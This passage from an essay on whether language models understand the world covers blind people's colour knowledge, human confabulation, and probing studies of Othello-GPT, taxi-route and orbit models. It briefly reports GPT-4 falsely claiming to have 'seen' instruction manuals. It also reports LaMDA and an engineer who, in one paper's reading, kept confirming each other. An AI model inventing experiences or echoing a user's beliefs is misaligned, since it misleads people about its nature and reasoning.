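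Blind people did best on shape and worst on colour. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, the results should have been reversed, because sighted people could describe colour in a word or two but gave long, vague descriptions of shape that often fitted several piles. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is.

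The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants answered that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same kind of inference sometimes led them to the right answer when most sighted people were wrong. Most blind participants (55%) answered that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while 75% of the sighted answered that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

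Kim and colleagues could not rule out another explanation that also goes back to Locke, which is that a blind person has felt round things and so can connect "round" to their experience, but can connect "white" only to other words. Interest and exposure may matter too. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that an animal's colour rarely matters in practice to a blind person, while a fruit's colour can show whether it is ripe. Blind people know the colours of fruit and vegetables fairly well.

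Knowing an object's colour is also different from knowing how colour works. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind people can’t see color* (2021), people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also judge that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. But *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only half the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. Some blind people therefore seem to understand why objects of one kind share a colour without knowing which colour it is.

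### Colour knowledge in the brain

Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. If blind people understand colours through private comparisons like this, their knowledge still rests on senses other than sight. Ostarek and Bottini raise the same possibility for words such as "glimmer", since things that glimmer are often smooth to the touch. They think colour is a better test because only sight detects it.

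Brain imaging gives some evidence against the trumpet theory. In one experiment that Ostarek and Bottini review, blind and sighted people judged how similar pairs of colours were while in a scanner. Activity in part of the visual cortex reflected these similarities in sighted people, while in blind people activity in areas involved in language did. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, compared blind and sighted people's knowledge of the colours of familiar objects. Fruit and vegetables of similar colours produced similar activity near the front of the temporal lobe in both groups, but only sighted people showed this pattern in the visual area that responds to colour. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* proposes that the brain stores knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language.

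A scan can show that a brain area carries information about colour, but brain damage can provide better evidence of whether the person relies on that information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, studied 33 people who had had strokes, mostly outside the visual areas being studied. The patients looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. Patients with more damage to the fibres connecting the visual cortex to a language area had weaker colour information in the visual cortex. They also did worse on tests of what colour things normally are, though all of them could match the word "red" to a red patch.

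These patients had seen fruit all their lives, so the result suggests that even sighted people's knowledge of colour depends partly on a connection with language. Strokes damage many things at once, but the link remained when Liu and colleagues controlled for total damage and for the state of an earlier visual pathway. The result does not show that language alone would be enough.

### Blind people, sighted people and language models

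Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 trained only on text how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of roughly the same shape. In each pair, many colours helped one object serve its purpose but were irrelevant or distracting for the other. One pair was a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and painkillers.

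Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the objects that benefited from colour. On average, a sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's correlated at 0.59 with that group's. Blind and sighted people's answers both correlated at 0.50 with GPT-4's. Blind people often explained their answers by what the maker wanted. One pointed out that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

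The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. Hauptman and colleagues compared each person with the average of 40 sighted people, which smooths out individual oddities, but they had only one set of answers from the model. Still, some of its answers were very odd, such as giving scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did.

More surprisingly, GPT-4's differences within the pairs had a correlation of 0.60 with blind people's but only 0.23 with sighted people's, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. With only 30 pairs, this is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned about colour in the same way as blind people. The model is much less like them on plain colour facts. Hauptman and colleagues note that it correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls.

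The amount of text may explain this. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, and that a large language model learns from 1,000 to 100,000 times as many. A model can therefore store descriptions that a person would never come across or would forget. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 infers colours from what objects are for, as blind people seem to, or reaches similar answers mainly by memory. Relying on memory can mislead a model, because people tend to mention colours that are unusual. Some smaller models give green as the colour of a banana, probably for this reason.

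Other comparisons show that text captures much, but not all, of the information about the senses. Akshi, Pernell and colleagues (2024), in *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, asked blind people, sighted people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how likely someone was to see or hear something in various situations, such as at a glance from a block away. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, and the models' answers followed the same pattern, although both models underestimated what people can perceive. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models did much worse on features that involve the senses or movement.

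Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study in which colour-blind and colour-seeing adults associated colours with invented words and abstract ideas in very similar ways. GPT's associations were consistent but quite different from those of both groups. Most colour-blind people see some colours, so the similarity between the two groups doesn't show how much the colour-blind adults had learned from language.

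Xie and Alanwar compare a text-only model to a person born blind. The comparison works for colour, but *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that, unlike language models, blind people can touch and hear. A blind person has felt fur and ice, knows what it is to perceive something, and has spent years asking questions and being corrected. So they have the directly grounded words that, on Harnad's view, a text-only model lacks.

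The studies therefore count against Locke's view that words can teach nothing about a property the learner has never perceived. They show that people can make up for one missing sense with language and their remaining senses, but not that a learner could do without all the senses at once.

### Reasons people make up

Hauptman and colleagues also asked for reasons. GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals by writing, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", though it had never seen a manual. A sighted person could have given the same reason truthfully, and the model had presumably learned from people who did. But people also give false reasons like this and sincerely believe them, which psychologists call confabulation.

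The best-known examples come from people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to relieve severe epilepsy. After the operation, what a person sees to the left of centre reaches only the right half of the brain, but the left half usually controls speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with his left hand.

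The shovel went with the snow, but when Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked P.S. why he had chosen it, he answered at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that was speaking had seen the claw and the shovel but not the snow, and the explanation fitted what it had seen. Gazzaniga later argued that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for what the person does.

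The experimenters knew the explanation was wrong because they had controlled what each hemisphere saw, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. But only a few such patients have taken part in detailed studies, and their brains had been through years of epilepsy as well as surgery, so these studies can't show how often other people confabulate.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues studied this in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

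Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. The others explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found no clear difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. They called the effect choice blindness.

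The experiment shows that a sincere, detailed and confident reason can be false and still sound just like a true one. It doesn't show that people never know why they choose things. A participant might accurately describe what is attractive about the photograph in front of them, even though this doesn't explain their earlier choice. Choosing between strangers' faces also matters less than choosing a job or a house.

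People also overestimate how well they can explain the world. In the first of a series of studies published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students to rate their understanding of 48 things on a scale from 1 to 7. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a cylinder lock, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by about a point. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

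The drop was much smaller or absent when people had to give the plot of a film or describe how to do something, such as bake biscuits, so general overconfidence would not explain the result. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake being able to see how a device works when they look at it for being able to explain it from memory. The illusion was stronger for devices with more of their parts in view.

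When the students tried to write out each step, they saw that some were missing, without anyone telling them they were wrong. People can therefore do some checking alone, at least when someone makes them go into detail. This check is limited because a complete explanation can still be false. Le Verrier, for example, could have written out every step of the case for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

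### Judging other people's arguments

In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an account of how people get things right even though they are so easily satisfied with their own explanations. They argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. On this view, a speaker can start with a weak, one-sided argument because listeners, who could be misled, are stricter and will object if it isn't good enough. The theory offers a psychological reason why the tradition of criticism that Popper described works better than self-criticism.

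In 2016, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier adapted the choice-blindness trick to test whether people judge arguments more critically when they think someone else made them. People solved logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later, they evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other participants, but one was their own. In two experiments, 56% and 58% of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was bad, so they weren't just being hostile to strangers.

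The design makes the result harder to interpret. For the trick to work, the experimenters also had to tell participants that their original answer was different. Some may have rejected the argument to defend that answer, not because they applied higher standards to other people. These are different habits, though Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts both.

Discussion can greatly improve people's answers. In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave people a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of those working alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. But in this puzzle, someone who finds the right answer can usually show the others why it is right. When a question has no answer that can be demonstrated this way and everyone in a group already leans the same way, discussion often makes their views more extreme.

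The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning is for thinking as well as for arguing. People use it to imagine the consequences of different choices, which would be useful even to someone who never had to persuade anybody. His objection is mainly about why reasoning evolved. Even if it first evolved for planning, people might still be stricter with others than with themselves.

A listener who always agrees does not test what a speaker says. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. They argue that Lemoine and the model each kept confirming what the other had just said. Their paper interprets one published conversation and reports no experiment, but the exchange it describes is the opposite of the conditions under which Mercier and Sperber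 expect argument to work.

### How much fluency is worth as evidence

Since people also produce unchecked stories, a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, whoever or whatever produces it. How much weaker depends on how often fluency occurs without understanding. By Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{understands} \mid \text{fluent})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{understands})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{does not})} \times \frac{P(\text{understands})}{P(\text{does not})}$$

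A detailed explanation from a person is some evidence that they understand, since students in Rozenblit and Keil's study found it hard to fill in steps they didn't know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of people who understand flush toilets can explain them smoothly and in detail, and that 20% of people who don't understand them can too. Hearing such an explanation then makes the odds that the speaker understands four times higher, because 80% is four times 20%. A language model can write smoothly about nearly anything. If it would be equally fluent with or without understanding, its fluency is no evidence either way.

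Like the argument about science, the fact that people make things up is a fair answer to the claim that doing so proves a lack of understanding. P.S. was wrong about why he had pointed to the shovel, but he knew what shovels and chicken sheds were for. Similarly, GPT-4's false claim to have seen instruction manuals doesn't show that it knows nothing about them. But a fault that people and models share isn't evidence that they share an ability. We have other reasons to think that P.S. understood shovels, including that he could presumably have picked one up and used it, but evidence that a text-only model understands something would have to be of another kind.

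## Experiments with small models in worlds that are fully known

Looking inside a model can provide another kind of evidence. This is difficult with a commercial language model, because nobody knows everything its training text described or what its internal activity should match. So researchers also train small models from scratch on sequences from a world they control, such as a board game or a street grid. They know the state of that world at every step and can compare it with the model's internal activity. They also choose the training data, so they can make sure it never includes the state itself.

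### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines who holds each square, but a reader has to work out the position.

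In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in its training data mentioned a board, colours or rules, or indicated that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

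After training on random games, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The version trained on championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test games it had never seen.

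### How a probe reads the board

The next step was to look for the board inside the model. Li and colleagues ran the model on many unfinished games and recorded its activity at each layer, a vector of 512 numbers. For each game they also worked out what was on every square. They then trained a probe, a small predictor that takes the vector as input and outputs the state of a square. A linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one each for black, white and empty, and converts them into probabilities:

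$$p(\text{black}),\ p(\text{white}),\ p(\text{empty}) = \text{softmax}(W x)$$

Here *x* is the vector and *W* is a 3 × 512 table of weights. Training the probe changes *W* but not Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues scored the probes on activity they had not used to train them.

Even at the best layer, the linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of their own had an error rate of only 1.7% on the trained model, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained one.

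But a probe is itself a trained predictor. Since the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activity that only preserved a list of the moves. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with this problem. Their probes predicted parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. No language model could have learned those labels, so any success in predicting them came from the probe's own training. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones provides little evidence about the model, while 97% against 60% would be much better evidence.

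Probing an untrained network serves a similar purpose. It shows that the probe can't reconstruct the board from just any jumbled information about the moves. This test isn't quite conclusive, because training might give the model a more orderly record of the moves without giving it a representation of the board.

### Changing the board inside the model

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, and the model might never use it. Experimenters test whether the model uses it with an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's activity. Li and colleagues chose one square in an unfinished game, say a white one, and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read that square as black. Then they let the model continue from there. They repeated the change at several layers, because later layers also use unaltered activity from earlier in the game and can undo the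 change.

If the model uses its internal board, it should now favour the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Suppose there are *N* such moves. Li and colleagues took the model's top *N* choices and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves they left out. Over 1,000 cases, scored against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain success on boards that never occur in any game. Newman objected that a mere match in structure is trivial to find, but such a match couldn't explain these results either, because changing the internal board had the predicted effect on the output.

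In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. The probes had been trained to label discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT represents them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is all that matters for whether a move is legal. The direction in its activations that represents "mine" therefore corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe with a single set of weights cannot track the black discs through a game.

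| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| With an extra layer, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

This is better evidence for a board inside the model, because a linear probe can do little computing of its own. It also made interventions simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer changed a disc's owner, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding a different vector removed a disc from the internal board, with an average of 0.02 errors. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", and their interventions had worked, but a better choice of labels revealed a linear one. Their mistake was possible because a probe can find only the features its trainer chooses to label.

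Other models seem to learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### One board, many small rules

Othello-GPT apparently finds legal moves in a messier way than a person, who can apply one general rule to every line on the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the model's internal board first became correct with the layer at which its list of legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and more often as the board filled up. Near the end, most empty squares may be legal moves anyway, so the model could use a shortcut. It still used its internal board in endgames, because changing that board changed the predictions,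 with an average of only 0.112 errors.

Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the model in 2024 found evidence that it works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved at A4, B4 is occupied, and C4 belongs to that player, then B4 now belongs to that player too. This is true but covers only one square and one short line, so the model would need a great many rules like it. The researchers could not rule out that the model also had a single compact method, though they doubted it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continued the search for neurons that follow such rules. It still describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves.

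These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because local rules can produce a correct board, and the model does use that board. But they weaken the idea that the model has grasped the principle of the game. Someone who understood how discs flip could play on a 10 × 10 board at once, while rules about particular squares wouldn't help with the new squares. In this respect Othello-GPT falls somewhere between LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, and EQUATION, the general formula.

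### Programs that steer a robot

According to Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get the meaning of code from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard trained a model on programs paired with tests, using ordinary next-token training. The programs were in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles, turns left or right, and picks up or puts down markers. Each training text contained five pairs of 8 × 8 grids, followed by a program that would turn the first grid in each pair into the second. The texts never included the grids in between. After training on 500,000 such texts, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

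Jin and Rinard then looked for the missing grids in the model's activity. As the model wrote each instruction, they probed for the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes' scores rose during the second half of training, closely tracking the share of correct programs.

The activity might have contained only the starting grids and a list of instructions, which the probe had learned to carry out one by one. Ordinary control tasks would do little to test this, because their random labels would make carrying out the instructions useless and the probe would score low even if that was what it had learned to do. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and the activity but changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped left and right. In another, "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and "turn left" turned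 it right. If the activity contained only the grids and the instructions, a new probe should learn the invented meanings as easily as the real ones.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, which is evidence that the model had learned something about what the instructions do. But the most powerful probe scored 82.3% with the real meanings and 76.1% with scrambled ones, so most of its score is weak evidence of what the model had learned. Some of the difference between the two scores might come from the "after" grids in the prompt, which fit only the real meanings.

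Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represents instructions it hasn't written yet, but the evidence is weak. Their best probe predicted the robot's situation two instructions ahead 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the situation would stay the same. What they call an intervention changed the meanings of the instructions, not the model's activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose what to write.

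### Good directions from an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves doesn't prove that a model keeps track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, more than 99% of its moves are legal.

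Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides to generate routes, then trained models on those routes. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with varying traffic, and others from random walks.

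Each model's routes followed real streets to the destination 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. By the standards of the earlier Othello work, these models had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter measures. The first, compression, uses pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. A taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. They sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after the first route and checked whether it also allowed them after the second. The model failed if it ruled out even one.

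Distinction is about pairs of routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are then possible after the first route but not after the second, and the model should separate the two situations in the same way:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real differences that the model makes}}{\text{all real differences}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{differences the model makes that are real}}{\text{all differences the model makes}}$$

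They also tested detours. At each step, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one with some probability, and the model then had to find a new route. The table includes the same tests on the two Othello models that Li and colleagues trained. Its last three columns give the share of routes or games that stayed legal to the end.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
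|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

On shortest routes, the model handled detours worse than the 30-percentage-point drop in its success rate suggests. Training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about 32% of routes would contain one (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). It seems that nearly any detour made the model fail.

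Training data made a great difference. Shortest routes and expert games contain no mistakes, so a model trained on them never has to recover from one. Random walks and random games cover a much wider range of situations. The Othello model that provided the best evidence for an internal board was trained on random games, and it passed the stricter tests easily. So the Othello and taxi results are consistent, and they show that a model can predict expert behaviour very well without learning the world in which the experts act. It is still unclear which features of the data matter. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that games and street maps are too complicated to identify precisely which statistics produce the structure inside a model.

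The random-walk model is a harder case, because it coped with detours and still scored only 0.50 on compression. That score can exaggerate how inconsistent a model is. Suppose the 30 continuations contain 1,500 turns in total, and the model wrongly rules out one turn in 2,000. It would pass only about 47% of the time:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1500} \approx 0.47$$

To see what map this model implied, Vafa and colleagues had it write 6,400 routes and drew the streets those routes required, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The resulting map contained streets that ran in a different direction from their labels, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they drew a second map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

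Later work has looked for the map inside the model instead of reconstructing it from the output. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the random-walk model contains a "*highly faithful internal map*" of Manhattan. Intersections that allow the same next moves tend to have similar representations. A model could have an accurate map and still give impossible directions if it lost track of where it was or failed to use the map consistently. The paper recommends studying how a model represents its surroundings, tracks its position and uses both to make predictions, because neither good output nor a good internal map settles the question alone.

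The taxi models' failures also depended on the models' design and training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that models with more layers did substantially better on the Manhattan task, while wider layers hardly helped. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression scores for models trained to predict several tokens at a time. It also reports that they handled detours better when training included a constraint tying their internal states to what actually came next.

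### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same step in a model trained on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average).

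They reasoned that if a model has learned a world's underlying state, it should rely on that state when it learns something new from a few examples. They call their test an inductive bias probe, though unlike an ordinary probe it doesn't read the model's activity. They made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of a quantity calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They further trained a separate copy of the model on each set and compared the copies' answers on new orbits. Orbits in similar states should have received similar answers, but they often received different ones, and orbits in very different states sometimes received similar answers.

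In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all absurd. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When a simple predictor received the true masses and positions instead of a list of past positions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

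That comparison shows that the search for formulas works, but the simple predictor had a much easier job, because it did not have to extract the state from a sequence. A model can also score poorly on the inductive bias probe despite having learned a lot about the board. In Othello, a standard language model that had learned the game scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when both were then trained to tell which player had more discs, the model that had learned the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not. The first model may have scored poorly on the probe partly because it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which resembles what *World Modeling in Transformers* found for intersections.

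*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Neighbouring intervals began with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn from scratch that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it never fully did. The best linear reading of position from its token vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Because the model couldn't represent distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

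Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models plain numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The result then depended on how many past positions a model could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given a long history of positions, the model came to represent the ellipse, as Kepler did, but when given only two positions it represented the force, as Newton did. The model with the long history also made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's account over Newton's.

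It would be generous to say that the short-history model discovered Newton's law. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. For short time steps Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\mathbf{F}}{m}$$

Everything here except the force term comes directly from the input. A model that predicts the next position from the last two almost has to compute something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a person had to know what to probe for, and that the model doesn't state the law.

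On the view that science consists of stories that survive checking, the choice of checks matters. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force both pass the test of predicting more orbits. Only Newton's account can be used to predict what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy, and training a model on next-token prediction of ordinary orbits does little to favor that account.

### When an internal structure counts as a world model

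These experiments use "world model" in different ways. Vafa and colleagues look mainly at how a model behaves, and Li and colleagues at its internal representations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), by three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT, sets out criteria for the second approach. Good behaviour alone doesn't meet these criteria, because a program could predict noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of every possible game.

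Let *w* be the state of the world, *x* the input it produces and *f*(*x*) the network's activity at some layer. The network contains a world model if some function *g* turns that activity into a simplified description φ(*w*) of the world:

$$g(f(x)) \approx \varphi(w)$$

Both *g* and φ have to be simple, since with no limit on them almost anything would count. For Othello-GPT, *x* is the list of moves, *g* is the linear probe, and φ(*w*) is the board described in terms of mine, yours and empty. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

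- The world model is *learned* if an equally simple function could not read it directly from the input. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of some facts about the world, so finding such facts inside a network may show little about what the network has added.
- It is *emergent* if an equally simple function could not read it from the output. A network trained to name the mood of a review obviously has to represent mood.
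- It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the description predicts.

The table applies these conditions to the experiments above.

| Condition | Othello, random games | Robot programs | Taxi, random walks | Orbits, two positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable by a linear probe | Yes, 99.6% | Partly, 63.2% | Yes, 99% | Yes, R² 0.999 |
| Learned | Yes | Partly, as the scrambled meanings show | Yes, only 10% before training | Probably |
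| Emergent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as the task almost requires it |
| Causal | Yes | Not tested | Not tested in 2024 | Not tested |

Only Othello-GPT clearly meets every condition, and its representation of the board explains only part of what it does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for this, and describe the model as having a world model along with "a variety of brittle heuristics". They add that a general-purpose system may have only *local* world models, which work for some inputs and not others. Their criteria also require only a representation of how things are, so a network could meet them without being able to work out what would happen if someone acted differently. Many philosophers would require that ability before saying the network understands.

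The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work in 2023 as support for the view that "LLMs build world models", and connected this with understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show a model using a representation of the board, and has no objection if that is all someone means by understanding Othello. But calling the representation a world model does not justify a broader claim about understanding, because a system may reason well with a map it has acquired and still be unable to make a map of anywhere else.

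Othello is also an unusually favourable case for learning from text. The moves completely determine the board, and every game in the training data obeys the rules. Ordinary writing leaves out most facts about the world, and some of it is false.

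## What is found inside large language models

Researchers who train a small model on Othello know what is on every square after every move. Nobody has as complete a record of the world that ordinary text describes, so studies of large language models concentrate on questions with well-established answers, such as which colours look alike and where cities are. These studies use probes and interventions, as studies of small models do. But ordinary text is full of associations between words, and a probe that picks up only those associations can give results much like those from a probe that detects a map inside the model.

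### Colours, places and dates

For *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They calculated the average position of each of the 18 most common colour terms in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then recorded the activity of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models of the time, as the models processed the same terms in text such as "the skirt is red".

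The match was better than chance, but weak. At BERT's best layer, its activity matched CIELAB on which of two colours was more like a third (for example, whether orange or blue was more like red) roughly 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Kendall's τ, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, was therefore 0.24. A much simpler program called fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with, scored 0.23. BERT and ELECTRA did somewhat better than fastText when a probe had to predict each sample's position in the colour space. So ordinary text carries information about how colours look, but a program can extract much of it without a deep network.

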